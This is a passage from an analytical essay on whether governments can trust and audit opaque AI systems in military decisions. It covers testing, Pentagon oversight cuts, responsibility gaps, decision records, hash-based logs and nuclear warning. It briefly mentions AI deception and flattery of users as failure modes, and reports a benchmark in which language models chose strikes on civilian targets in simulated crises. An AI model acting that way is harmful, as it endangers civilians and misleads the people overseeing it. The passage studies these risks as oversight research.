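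Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, develops this into a general proposal that people should see themselves as handlers of opaque systems, not users, partly to keep responsibility in place. A person who lets a dog off the leash answers for what it does, even though the dog chose to do it, and Wood thinks a commander who deploys an opaque system should likewise answer for what the system does. Following the psychologists Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman, he also distinguishes trust that someone is capable from trust that they are reliable, sincere or ethical. Tests over a wide range of conditions can show that an opaque system is capable and reliable. If it always holds back when a target is unclear, Wood is willing, a little awkwardly, to call it ethical as well.

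A footnote in the same paper weakens the analogy. In 2024 Wood wrote that an animal psychologist would probably be far worse than the handler at predicting what a particular dog would do. By 2026 he accepted that familiarity may not lead directly to good predictions, that owners do not always predict better, and that a handler needs at least some technical knowledge.

Wood and Rebera add a default rule against using opaque systems. Their exception treats a person's judgement as a limited supply that tiredness and overload use up and rest restores. They imagine a commander watching an undeclared enemy mobilise. She can cope for now, but she will start to make mistakes if the enemy opens another front. If fixed-rule software and her subordinates cannot take enough of the load, she may give an opaque system some tasks, such as sorting surveillance data or intercepting missiles. The less she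 knows about the system, the tighter the limits she should set on where and for how long it runs.

This seems sensible for the tasks they list. An interceptor hits or misses within minutes, so the commander soon learns how well the system works. But in their example she still decides whether the mobilisation means war, and it is hard to see how anyone could get to know a model that answers that question as a handler knows a dog. Wood has watched Buddy sniff thousands of times, while a minister may never see the warning model face a real attack. If the ministry also adopts each new model within weeks of its release, its users must get to know a different one every few months. Waiting until judgement is running low adds another problem, because an exhausted commander is also less likely to notice that the system has gone wrong.

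### Reliability without insight

The idea that tested performance can take the place of reasons draws on reliabilism, a position in the theory of knowledge whose best-known defender is Alvin Goldman. Reliabilists hold that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, whether or not the believer understands the process. People were justified in trusting their eyesight, for example, long before anyone knew how the retina works. On this view, a minister could be justified in believing an opaque AI system's forecast if the system is in fact reliable.

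Officials need both a reliable model and evidence of its reliability, which testing is meant to provide. The philosopher Laurence BonJour imagined a man called Norman who has a perfectly reliable power of clairvoyance but no evidence that he has it. One day Norman finds himself believing that the president is in New York. He is right, but most people feel that he was not justified in believing it. A minister who trusted an untested model would be in the same position, even if the model turned out to be excellent.

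A harder problem for this view is deciding which process to test. The 70% warning can be grouped with all the model's forecasts, with its forecasts about this rival, or with those made while a rail strike is distorting the wagon count. The model might have an excellent record overall, a mediocre one on this rival, and none during rail strikes. Reliabilists call this the generality problem. A test report does not solve it, because someone still has to judge which past cases resemble the present one, and knowing what the model was responding to would help. Even when the right group is clear, it may contain too few cases to support a statistical conclusion.

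### Keeping a system to the conditions of its tests

A more cautious version of the view accepts this and restricts the system's use. CSET's 2025 brief *AI for Military Decision-Making*, by Emelia Probasco, Helen Toner and colleagues, recommends that armed forces scrutinize a decision support system's scope, the quality of its data, and how people interact with it. It also recommends training for operators, certification, and an officer in each unit to record the system's flaws and users' mistakes, as the services already do for accidents.

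For the minister's model, the certificate might cover ground attacks by one named rival, with all satellite feeds working and the rival's forces on a peacetime footing at the start. If a feed drops out, or the government has already called up its own reserves, the model is outside its tested conditions and no track record supports its 70% figure. The staff can check these conditions without understanding the model's weights. However, the ministry would have to withdraw the model in many of the crises for which it was bought.

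Language models are harder to confine to tested uses, because people can ask them about anything. Probasco, Burtell and colleagues note in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* that developers have begun to advertise automated systems that both analyse battlefield data and act on it. Nobody could test such a system on everything it might do.

Even a narrow system with a long record can end up operating outside the conditions it was tested in without anyone noticing. In 2003, American Patriot air defence batteries in Iraq shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. Kane and Chaudhry point out that the Patriot had been tested for decades. A Pentagon advisory panel later found that when the system's assumptions no longer held, the operators had no way to question its output.

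A recent benchmark shows some of what testers can measure in a language model. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated crises, set in three regions, in which GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1 played nations and chose military actions over many turns. All three models are now out of date. The benchmark counted attacks on civilian and dual-use targets and scored each action for expected harm to civilians.

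All three models attacked civilian objects, which the law of war forbids, with breach rates from 16.7% to 66.7%. LLaMA chose an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, and Gemini chose 0.90. The average harm score rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. A buyer could learn from these results that one model is much more dangerous than another, and that a model's advice may get harsher as a crisis goes on. The buyer would probably not learn either from reading the models' explanations of single choices.

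Ninety runs divided among three models and three regions leave only about ten for each combination. Drinkall also tested off-the-shelf models and does not claim to predict how versions adapted for military use would behave. The benchmark measures what a model tends to recommend, and Drinkall does not claim that it checks answers against a correct one, since strategic choices rarely have a correct answer. A model could pass it by never recommending an attack on a hospital and still be very bad at judging whether a rival is about to invade.

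### Right answers for the wrong reasons

William Boothby, a retired air commodore and former deputy director of the Royal Air Force's legal services, raises the main objection in *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026), an article for West Point's Lieber Institute. He asks whether good test results can justify using a system that may be reaching right answers for wrong reasons, and may later apply the same logic with disastrous consequences.

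If foreign newspapers reported heavily on the border before every attack in the warning model's training data, the network may have learned to rely on press coverage more than on troop movements. It would do well in any test that used past crises, because the coverage was there each time. If a rival then prepares quietly and no journalist notices, the same model, unchanged since it passed the test, gives a 5% chance of attack.

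Testers could check whether a warning depends on press coverage by removing the coverage from the data on an old crisis, leaving the troop positions unchanged, and seeing whether the warning disappears. This works on a black box, so the objection doesn't defeat testing altogether, but someone has to suspect the press coverage first. Boothby wants testers to have a complete list of what can make a system go wrong, from bias and enemy hacking to flattery of the user and deception by the AI, and to check that the system reliably alerts its operator when something is wrong. No one could promise a complete list for a network with 1.2 million weights. Wood's designers would use explanations to find the faults that nobody had thought of. Wood's position therefore still relies on people examining a model's reasoning, though they do it before deployment and after failures, and the minister never sees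 it.

Wood's reply to critics relies on the familiar point that people trust one another even though they are opaque too. There is good evidence that people are opaque. In a 1970s experiment, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose among four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but did not mention its position when they explained their choice. An intelligence analyst's explanation of her own hunch may be no more reliable.

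Boothby agrees that people make mistakes, probably more of them as war speeds up, but he thinks investigators can identify and understand a human error, others can learn from it, and people can forgive it. With an AI system, he thinks, investigators may not find out what went wrong in time, or ever. The Vincennes case supports him. The ship's recorded data showed the airliner climbing while crew members reported that it was descending, and investigators could compare the recording with the testimony without perfect insight into anyone's mind.

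The difference is one of degree, since engineers can rerun a model and can often retrain it to get the failed case right. But they can't easily tell whether the retraining removed the fault or only hid it, or what else it changed. A fault in a widely used model also spreads further than one analyst's mistake. Her odd theory about railway wagons affects her own reports, whereas the same fault in the model affects every office that relies on it, and all of them will seem to agree.

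### A threshold for each purpose

Boothby expects states to treat trustworthiness as a matter of degree. He proposes that they measure it and set a minimum in national policy for each use of AI, depending on what the system is for and how bad its mistakes would be. Testers would report whether a system meets the minimum for its intended use. On a scale from zero to ten, most uses of force would need a high or very high score. He suggests that a decision to go to war or to use a nuclear weapon may require a ten.

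Relying on tested performance is attractive because it avoids arguments about whether "AI" in general deserves trust. A system for scheduling fuel deliveries and one for predicting an invasion would face different tests. It also gives commanders some protection. Boothby thinks they may assume that the systems issued to them are lawful if they use them within the specified limits, which places much of the burden on those who did the testing.

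But nobody has built the scale, and it is unclear what a tester would have to observe to give a six rather than a seven, or how to combine a good record in ordinary weeks with no record in a crisis. No finite number of tests can justify a ten, which means absolute confidence. If Boothby's suggestion for decisions on war is taken literally, no opaque system could make them, and many human advisers would also fail the standard. He may intend something less strict for a forecast that is only one of several inputs, though he doesn't give a number for it.

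### The case for fielding systems early

All this assumes there is time to test first. The US government's recent policy rests on the view that waiting is dangerous. The Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Pentagon, accepted in its AI strategy of 9 January that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The strategy lists testing and certification among the "blockers" to rapid fielding, along with contracting and hiring rules, and creates a board that can waive any requirement not set by law. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had explained the reasoning in November 2025, when he said the department meant to accept more risk in buying weapons to reduce the risk in operations.

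The argument for this view is serious, because delay can also do harm. An army that spends a year testing a new model keeps using the old one meanwhile, and if the old one makes more errors, the delay leads to extra errors that no test report will record. Rivals may not wait that long. The new tools can also save a great deal of labour. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) describes an exercise in which a US Army corps used Maven to do with 20 people the targeting work that had taken 2,000 in 2003. A commander without such a tool may have to rush decisions that a better-equipped one could consider properly.

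Supporters can also argue that use in the field is the best test, because no laboratory reproduces an enemy who is trying to win. The strategy calls for continuous field experiments, with operators giving feedback in days instead of years. The developers of the Ukrainian-NATO drone model can improve their forecasts in roughly this way.

President Trump's order of 5 June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), keeps the emphasis on speed but makes "assurance" one of its four pillars. Agencies must ensure that AI systems are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The order defines robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, including those outside a system's intended conditions, which is more than the CSET brief's approach would require. It gave officials 120 days, until early October, to submit standard testing methods, and called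 for an AI test range if Congress provides the money. Vendors may not materially alter a system without the government's knowledge and approval, which matters because test results for one version may not hold for the next.

Kane and Chaudhry think the department was right to clear away old barriers, but they object that the order neither assigns responsibility for assurance to a particular office nor directs any funding to it. They also give reason to doubt that use has produced much evidence so far, writing that nobody inside or outside the Maven programme can say how many of its identifications in the Iran campaign were correct. In the latest public figures, from 2024, Maven identified objects correctly 60% of the time and human analysts 84%. Use yields evidence only if somebody checks the results. Under the strategy, funding decisions depend on how much people use a system and on its effect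 on missions, but a widely used system may still be inaccurate.

### Who does the testing

Test results are more credible when the testers don't work for the people who built the system or want to field it. In 1983, after scandals that included rifles malfunctioning in Vietnam, Congress created an independent testing office for the Pentagon, the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation. It oversees tests of whether weapons work in realistic conditions and reports to the defence secretary and Congress.

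In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink. It had 126 authorised civilian posts before the order, according to Military Times. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, lists 30 in June 2025 and 45 in January 2026. The land warfare team went from 19 posts to 4 and then 5, and the cyber team from 10 to 5 and then 9. Two units closed altogether, one of which had dealt with emerging technologies.

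The number of programmes under the office's oversight fell from 265 to 173 in a year. Some left the list because their tests or the programmes themselves had ended, so the cuts do not account for the whole drop. By February 2026 the list included only 15 of about 110 programmes on a fast-track route for buying weapons, and staff told GAO that the services might use that route to avoid testing. Staff also said they had taken on more programmes than before, or ones outside their expertise. They saw an increased risk that weapons would reach troops with undocumented shortcomings. GAO accepts that the reorganisation streamlined some processes, and it identified no weapon that had reached troops with an undetected fault.

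The department defends the cuts by saying that the office was doing unnecessary work. *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* quotes Hegseth's memo, in which he called the functions he cut redundant, non-essential and not required by law, and said they hindered deploying the best systems quickly. He projected savings of $300 million a year. The department sent GAO technical comments on a draft of the audit, and by June 2026 the test office was analysing its own staffing and workload. A report Congress had requested on the effects of the cuts was still missing in May.

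Restoring the office would not by itself solve the problem for AI. The office deals with weapons, so a model that advises a minister might never appear on its list. Kane and Chaudhry write that it has not adapted its methods to general-purpose models that change every few months. The Pentagon's office for responsible AI might take on the work, but Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* that it had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. Congress authorised a testing sandbox and an evaluation team for AI, but by August the department had set up neither. In the meantime, Kane and Chaudhry write, the department relies on benchmarks that the vendors supply.

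Outsiders can now see less of the test results as well. Terrill (2026), in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, reports that the test office has removed all its public reports from its website. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross wrote to Hegseth on 12 August to ask what analysis the removal was based on, since all the annual reports were unclassified (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). The law still entitles Congress to an unclassified version. An allied defence ministry considering buying a weapon the office had tested would have to ask the Pentagon or the manufacturer how it performed.

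## The view that accountability depends on records and overseers

A system that passes every test will still be wrong some of the time, and somebody then has to answer for what people did with its output. Many lawyers and officers think governments can hold people accountable without understanding the model's calculations. They want agencies to record what the system and the officials did, and outsiders to have the power to examine those records and ask questions. If an older philosophical argument is right, this won't be enough, because when a learning machine causes harm there may be nobody it is fair to blame.

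### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from the idea that people are responsible only for what they control. With an ordinary machine, the maker passes control to the owner through the instruction manual. If someone uses a candle properly and the house burns down, the owner is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the maker is. Matthias thinks machines that keep learning while in use break this arrangement. In one example, the lifts in an office tower keep adjusting to the flow of passengers, and one day a lift leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, at great cost. The owner gave no order that caused the delay. The maker could not have predicted it, because the software had changed its own settings since it left the factory. The delay was not quite a defect either, since a system that learns by trial and error has to make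 errors. Matthias expects more such cases because he doubts that society will give up these machines.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied the argument to war. He imagines a robot aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The programmers may have warned the buyers about the risk, and if the robot has learned from experience, blaming the programmers would be like blaming parents for what their grown children do. Blaming the commander becomes less fair the more autonomously the robot chooses its targets. Punishing the robot makes no sense unless it can suffer. Sparrow compares it to a child soldier, who is independent enough to escape an adult's control but not mature enough to take the blame. He holds that a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death, and concludes that armies should not use such weapons.

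The minister's warning model has no aims and picks no targets. Sparrow accepts that if a weapon is merely unpredictable, using it is like firing long-range artillery, where the officer who gives the order accepts the risk that a shell will land in the wrong place. By that reasoning, a minister who orders a strike because of a network's forecast is responsible for the strike. But Sparrow adds that a version of the problem remains even when a human makes the final decision. His example is a fighter pilot whose display uses AI to label other aircraft as friend or foe. If a label is wrong, it is unclear whether the pilot is to blame for trusting it. The minister has days rather than seconds to decide, so lack of time is a weaker excuse for not questioning the forecast.

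### Answering for the choice to rely on a system

The main reply to Matthias and Sparrow is that people who choose to field a system or act on its output are accountable for those choices. Filler (2026) argues in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* that any accountability gap comes from an institution's deliberate or negligent choice. When negligence causes a ship to collide with another, the US Navy removes the captain even if she was asleep in her cabin, because she was supposed to build a crew that could sail safely without her. Filler thinks trusting an algorithm without questioning it is no different from giving an order to fire based on an unverified report.

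Filler is especially worried about software that predicts an enemy's intentions. If a system forecasts an imminent attack with high confidence, leaders may feel forced to strike, and the algorithm becomes a scapegoat. A percentage can also make several possible futures look like one measured risk, so starting a war seems like ordinary risk management.

If Filler is right, the minister's committee can ask many questions without knowing why the network produced 70%. It can ask why the ministry bought the model, what the tests showed, whether anyone mentioned the rail strike, and what else the minister read that morning. People can answer all of these questions, and the questions concern conduct, as Bovens's definition of accountability requires.

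Some philosophers would assign responsibility in advance. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, allots it through the military chain of command. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose a "blank check", in which a person of high standing accepts responsibility for whatever the machine does. Volvo has made a similar promise about accidents involving its self-driving cars. This works well for compensation, because an injured pedestrian mostly needs somebody to pay, but less well for a war. A general who accepted responsibility can resign, but that wouldn't explain the failure and might end the inquiry before anyone had found the fault.

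The reply is weaker in criminal law. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) points out that causing harm is not enough for legal responsibility, which also requires intent, knowledge or recklessness. A prosecutor would have trouble showing any of these if the machine behaved in a way nobody expected. This is less of a problem for parliaments, which can remove a minister who was only careless.

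Filler also holds that nobody may use a system, ethically or legally, if people cannot reliably understand it in the setting where they use it. On a strict reading, this would rule out the minister's network, and Filler would then agree with those who demand reasons.

A further weakness is the number of people involved. Müller and colleagues divide them into developers, users, and the "integrators" who fit the software into an organisation. Nobody notices the integrators while things go well, and when something fails, people tend to blame the design or the user. Integrators are sometimes temporary contractors whom a powerful user can overrule or dismiss.

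Suppose a vendor trained the warning model, and another firm supplied the wagon counts. An integrator removed the margin of error from the screen because the minister's office had asked for a single number. The official who gave the morning briefing knew about the rail strike but assumed the model had allowed for it. Each acted fairly reasonably, but together they produced a false alarm. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. *Resolving responsibility gaps for lethal autonomous weapon systems* (2022) offers a theory of collective responsibility as a solution, but a committee cannot question a collective, so it needs the names of the individuals involved.

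Without a record of who did what, people may blame whoever was operating the system. Devitt (2022) warns that society will probably punish operators after an incident, while those who create, deploy and maintain the system face little accountability. She also argues that people who acted on bad information are not to blame unless they kept themselves from being better informed. A minister who deliberately avoided asking questions could still be to blame under that exception.

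### An opaque model inside a secret institution

The committee can ask its questions only if it knows that the model exists. Ashley Deeks, who coined the phrase "double black box", was a deputy legal adviser at the US National Security Council in 2021–22. In *Losing public law values*, the Miller Center's excerpt from her 2025 book, she argues that secrecy already makes it hard to tell whether officials are acting lawfully and competently, to find out who made a mistake, and to make the government give reasons. She expects AI to make all of this harder. After an American drone strike, for example, outsiders may not know whether the military or the CIA carried it out. If an algorithm contributed, they must also work out whether the agency, the developer or a contractor was at fault, and the US freedom of information law does not apply to contractors.

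Deeks expects government lawyers to be among the first people to lose influence. They may be unable to find out what data a contractor used to train a model, or whether somebody collected it illegally. Government lawyers have made mistakes with simpler technology. The office that oversees US intelligence once misunderstood how the National Security Agency's surveillance tools worked, and misinformed the court that supervises them.

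Engineers make legal choices without always noticing. *The Double Black Box* (Rozenshtein, Deeks and Patja, 2025), a podcast about the book, describes an experiment in which 52 programmers, in three groups, wrote software to enforce a speed limit. One group had to follow the letter of the law, another its intent, and the third a detailed specification. Given the same driving data, the groups' programs issued very different numbers of tickets, partly because the programmers had to decide whether three seconds of speeding counted as an offence. Similarly, whoever built the warning model had to decide whether a border raid counts as an attack, probably without consulting a lawyer.

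Legislators depend on the executive for their information. In 1964 Congress authorised the use of force in Vietnam after the White House falsely claimed that North Vietnam had attacked two American destroyers. With AI, Congress might not know that a model had helped write the intelligence report it was reading. Deeks doesn't expect much from the courts, which see few cases of this kind and usually defer to the government. Inspectors general, the watchdogs inside US agencies, can see secret files but have as much trouble as everyone else understanding a neural network. Leaks and quarrels between agencies sometimes bring bad decisions to light, but Deeks thinks AI may weaken these checks too.

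Deeks hopes that allies, technology companies, journalists and whistleblowers can make up for part of the loss. Allies work alongside American forces, so they see some of the tools, and they can refuse to cooperate. She has become less hopeful about the companies. At a panel in September 2025, she said they seemed less interested in the ethics of their technology than when she began writing, according to Virginia Law Weekly's *Panel Discusses Professor Deeks’s New Book, The Double Black Box*. At the same event, Martin Lederman, a law professor at Georgetown, said that intelligence staff under the Trump administration had to give the president the intelligence he wanted or lose their jobs.

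### What Deeks proposes

Deeks's main proposal is a law modelled on the one for covert action. The president would have to approve each high-risk use of AI in national security, after advice from several agencies and their lawyers, and then notify Congress. Just Security's *The Double Black Box*, an article she wrote before the book appeared, also proposes a joint congressional committee on AI with permanent expert staff, and suggests that Congress should at least require regular reports if it cannot agree on a full statute.

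On the podcast, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein objected that these measures open the outer box but not the inner one. Congress can summon an official, who may truthfully say that nobody knows why the system chose one target over another. Deeks conceded most of this but thought oversight could help indirectly. Congress could withhold funding from a system until its error rate fell, and if legislators regularly asked for a system's explanation, officials would make sure to buy systems that give one. The threat to funding seems the better idea because, as Deeks points out, a system can produce a convincing explanation that has little to do with its calculation, and an agency that needs something to tell a committee might accept it.

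Patel (2025), in *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI*, supports reporting to Congress but doubts that the covert action model fits. Officials can report a covert operation as a single event, but a system that supports a command centre may run continuously, so somebody has to decide which of its outputs to report. For the warning model, the law might require a report whenever the forecast passes 50%, or whenever it contributes to an order to move troops. The first rule could overwhelm the committee with false alarms. The second would omit the days when the model forecast 5% and the government relaxed.

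Patel, who works on national security at the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, is also sceptical about leaving the executive to check itself. Deeks calls for "radical transparency" from agencies and cites the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons as an example. Patel replies that the directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" without defining "appropriate" or saying who decides. Voluntary disclosures might be boilerplate. Privacy and civil liberties offices inside the agencies have historically lacked the access and money to do their jobs, and the agencies' chief AI officers have to both promote and police AI.

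Even so, Patel wants to strengthen these internal watchdogs rather than abandon them. Congress could set minimum staffing levels and have the watchdogs answer directly to its committees. This combination is reasonable because insiders have the clearances and the committees have the power to protect them. Recent law does only part of this. According to Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, the defence act for fiscal 2026 requires a standard framework for assessing the Pentagon's AI models and a steering committee of senior officials to set policy on advanced AI, but the department runs both itself. In *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress in October 2026 to write stronger protections into the next act.

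### What an overseer would need to see

Patel asks whether legislators would need an inventory of a system's outputs, case studies or simulations, and whether their staff could understand them. That depends on what an overseer wants to find out. An auditor of the warning model could have any of the following kinds of access.

| Access | What the auditor can do | What remains hidden |
|---|---|---|
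| Queries only | Enter invented crises, change one input at a time, and look for strange jumps in the forecast | Where the model's habits came from, and whether the ministry uses the same version |
| Model internals | Run unlimited tests on a separate machine, and trace which inputs and units raised a forecast | What most of the units mean, and how officials used the forecasts |
| Training data | Look for mislabelled crises, illegally collected records, missing kinds of attack, and test cases that slipped into the training set | What the network made of the data |
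| Deployment records | Compare forecasts with events, and see who read each one and what they did | Faults that have not yet caused an error |

Query access is the least burdensome kind of access for an agency to grant, and the easiest to abuse. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests because their software detected the test and ran the engine more cleanly. A vendor could likewise give auditors a better model than the one it supplies to the ministry. An auditor who has the model's weights can check whether they match the weights in use.

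More technical access is not always more useful. Without deployment records, an auditor who had all of a model's weights could learn a great deal about the network but could not tell whether the minister behaved sensibly. A parliamentary committee would probably do better with the records and an expert who could query the model on its behalf. A technical inspector checking whether a model relies more on press coverage than on information about troops would want the training data.

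Secrecy makes some of this access very hard to get. A US official with clearance for nuclear secrets may have none for counterterrorism. An auditor of a model that combines satellite images, intercepted calls and reports from agents might therefore need permission to see several sets of secrets. Few people have all those clearances and also understand neural networks.

### What a decision record should contain

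Filler warns against confusing traceability with accountability. A log shows how a system reached an output, but only a person can answer for what happened next. Filler still values logs, and thinks AI systems may leave better ones than people do, because software can record the information it considered and the options it rejected, while a commander's memory of a crisis is unreliable. *Integrators at War* also asks for thorough documentation. A usable record of the minister's decision would have at least these entries:

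- Inputs: all 200 numbers, with the source and time of each, and a note of any feed that was down.
- Model version: the exact weights, software and settings, and for a language model the full prompt and any documents it retrieved.
- Output: the 70% forecast, the event it refers to, and the period it covers.
- Stated confidence: any range around the forecast, such as 45% to 85%, and any alert that the situation differs from the training data.
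- What the user saw: a copy of the screen or the briefing paper, because an official may have left out the range on the way up.
- The decision and its reasons: who decided, when, what other evidence they had, and who disagreed.

The minister's reasons are the hardest part of the record to get right. The minister should write them before anyone knows the outcome, since people easily persuade themselves later that they had doubts all along. But ministers who expect a committee to read their reasons may write something bland, or make the real decision in an unrecorded conversation. The ministry also needs to record the warnings it didn't act on. Otherwise nobody can tell how often it ignored a warning similar to one that led to action.

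### Lodging a hash with an inspector

A ministry that keeps its own records can change them. It could send copies to an inspector every morning, but it may not want to share the names of its sources. It could instead send a cryptographic hash of the records. A hash function is a public formula that turns a file of any length into a short string of characters, which is 64 characters long for the widely used SHA-256. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single digit in the file gives a completely different one.

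Suppose the model issues its warning at 06:00 on 3 March. The ministry's software writes the record to a file, adds a long random number, and calculates

hash = SHA-256(record + random number)

where the plus sign means placing one after the other. At 06:02 it sends the 64 characters to the inspector general, whose office stamps them with the time and stores them. The inspector doesn't learn what the record says. The random number prevents guessing, because without it anyone who knew the other entries could try every percentage from 0 to 100 and see which one gave the right hash. At 09:30 the minister orders a strike, and the ministry lodges the hash of a second file, which contains the order, the reasons and the first hash.

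Eight months later, with no sign that the rival had planned an attack, an aide changes 70% to 90% in the archived file. When the committee asks for the record, the inspector's staff run the file through SHA-256 and get 64 characters that don't match the lodged hash. To avoid detection, the aide would have needed a different file with the original hash, and finding one by trial would take around 2²⁵⁶ attempts. The ministry could have prepared two files with the same hash before lodging it. That would take only around 2¹²⁸ attempts, still far beyond any existing computer.

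If the characters match, the committee knows that this exact file existed by 06:02 on 3 March, but not that it was accurate. Somebody could have entered false wagon counts, or recorded a screen that the minister never saw, and the hash would still match. The ministry could also have run the model five times, lodged five hashes, and shown the committee only the file that suited it. Numbering the runs consecutively would reveal the other four, but not unlogged runs on a second copy of the model.

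The hash also cannot be used to recover a lost file. An inspector who holds only the 64 characters can prove that a record existed but cannot read it, so keeping an encrypted copy as well, with the key at a court, would be safer. The scheme also depends on an inspector whom the minister cannot easily dismiss or pressure. Patel wrote in July 2025 that the Trump administration was making sweeping cuts to the staff and budgets of overseers, and Hegseth had already ordered cuts to the Pentagon's weapons testing office. Lodging the same hash with a court and with opposition members of the committee would cost almost nothing.

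None of this tells the committee why the model gave 70%, or whether the minister was right to believe it.

### Running the old model again

With the right records, investigators can also replay the forecast. They load the archived weights, enter the inputs from 3 March, and see whether the model outputs 70% again. If it does, the logged inputs and model are consistent with the logged output. They can then set the wagon count to its normal level and run the model again. If the forecast falls to 15%, the wagons had a large effect, and the committee has good reason to ask what the ministry knew about the rail strike. This helps answer the committee's original question of whether the minister had bad luck or a bad model. The investigators should interpret the second run with care, though, because the training data may not have included a rival with troops on the move and no extra wagons.

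An exact replay can be difficult. Computers round numbers as they add, so the order of addition can change the result. In standard computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Chips that do thousands of sums at once may not combine them in the same order each time. This would probably change the warning model's forecast by much less than a percentage point. But a language model produces text one piece at a time, and each piece affects the next, so a tiny difference early on can lead to a different report. Many language models also choose words partly at random. Investigators may have to run such a model a few hundred times and see how often it recommends a strike.

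Frequent model replacement is a bigger obstacle. The Pentagon wants the leading models within 30 days of release. A ministry on that schedule could change models several times before a committee meets eight months after a strike. Investigators could put the old inputs into the current model, but they would learn little from its output about the warning the minister received. If the vendor ran the old model on its own computers, the ministry may never have had a copy.

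Lack of storage space would be a weak reason for not keeping copies of a model. The warning model's 1.2 million weights take about five megabytes, roughly as much as a photograph. A language model with a trillion weights might take two terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. The ministry would also need the old software, chips that can run it, and a contract that obliges the vendor to preserve every version that contributed to a decision. A system that keeps learning after delivery, like Matthias's lifts, would need a new copy each time its weights changed.

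### Checks between states

If the 70% warning came from an ally's model, a complete record in the minister's office would not be enough. The committee has no power to summon the ally's engineers, and the ally may have deleted its logs. Müller and colleagues suggest that standards for documentation and accountability should work across allied nations. A modest version would have allies agree on what a decision record contains and how long to keep old models. A minister receiving an allied warning could then at least see its range, the model version and the state of the data feeds.

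States have less reason to accept such standards with rivals. A rival that knows which indicators a model counts can fool it more easily. Training data may expose a spy or a broken cipher. Admitting that the system performs badly in winter might encourage a rival to attack then. But a government might want its rival to know that no forecast can launch a strike without human approval, since a rival that fears an automatic response may be more likely to strike first. The government could say so without revealing any data, though the rival would have to trust the statement.

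An international audit body could in theory check such promises, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency checks whether states are diverting nuclear material. Rozenshtein and colleagues discuss why this kind of arms control is hard to copy. Nuclear weapons are difficult to make, governments build them, they have few civilian uses, and inspectors can count them, while AI differs on every point. A state could lodge the hash of its warning model with an international body and let inspectors test the model in a guarded room. Inspectors could use the hash to confirm that the model hadn't changed since their last visit, but they couldn't rule out that the state was using another model elsewhere.

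Deeks thinks cyber operations are a better guide. States have agreed that existing international law applies to them and accepted some vague, non-binding norms, but have made little further progress, mostly because they don't trust one another. She expects groups such as NATO to agree privately on more specific rules about testing and approval by senior officials. Handrinos (2026), in *Accountability Within the Double Black Box*, reports that in March Deeks was still sceptical about international agreements and put more hope in domestic law, where she predicted small steps unless there was a major crisis.

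Patel is more patient about international rules, pointing out that the United Nations took 18 years to move from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights to an agreed treaty on civil and political rights, and that the treaty took another ten to come into force. This is a fair reply to people who think such rules are hopeless, but it doesn't much help a ministry whose model will be out of date next month.

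### What would show that secret systems can be audited

There is some evidence that outsiders can examine secret programmes without ruining them. Congress has required the US government to review important opinions of its surveillance court for release. Patel writes that the public has learned from the redacted opinions how certain programmes work and whether agencies obeyed the rules. But nobody can read a neural network the way a judge can read a surveillance rule.

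A government could find out more by testing its auditors. Suppose officials take 200 old decision records and secretly introduce 20 faults. They alter some files, delete others, swap one model version for another, and make a copy of the warning model react strongly to stranded railway wagons. They then give everything to cleared auditors from outside the agency who don't know how many faults there are. The hashes should expose the altered files. Finding the reaction to wagons would be much better evidence that people can audit the model itself, especially if the auditors didn't also report dozens of nonexistent faults.

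The government could publish the number of faults found and missed without revealing any sources. It could also invite an ally to run the trial, which would make the result more believable. An audit is of little use if nothing changes after it finds a fault, so the agency should also have to report how many systems it corrected or withdrew, and how long that took.

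## The view that some decisions should be closed to opaque predictions

Some people want to keep opaque predictions out of decisions such as nuclear launch altogether, because after a mistaken launch a government may have no chance to apply what an audit finds. They argue that a good average record is not enough where a single error would be intolerable. They also argue that nobody can test a nuclear warning model properly, because no country has ever detected a real nuclear missile attack and testers have only simulated ones. They conclude that officials making such a decision should disregard a prediction if they cannot learn how far to trust it. Boothby's suggestion that using a nuclear weapon may require complete confidence has much the same effect.

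This view is stricter than the familiar demand that a human should decide. The minister who receives the 70% warning and then chooses whether to strike already meets that demand. Under the stricter view, the minister would have to decide as if the warning had never arrived. People can't easily forget such a number, so in practice the staff would have to keep it out of the briefing.

### From the sensor to the launch order

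In the United States, satellites and radars watch for missile launches, and officers at command centres combine the readings and judge whether an attack is under way. If it seems to be, they alert the president, who can consult advisers, choose a prepared plan and order a launch. Lin explains in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that in every known system the order then passes down a chain of people who are supposed to check that it is genuine. American policy allows launch on warning, meaning that the president can launch before the incoming warheads land. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington think tank, estimates that this could leave less than 20 minutes to decide. AI could sort sensor data, estimate whether a detected launch is part of an attack, propose targets and responses, or carry out the American launch itself.

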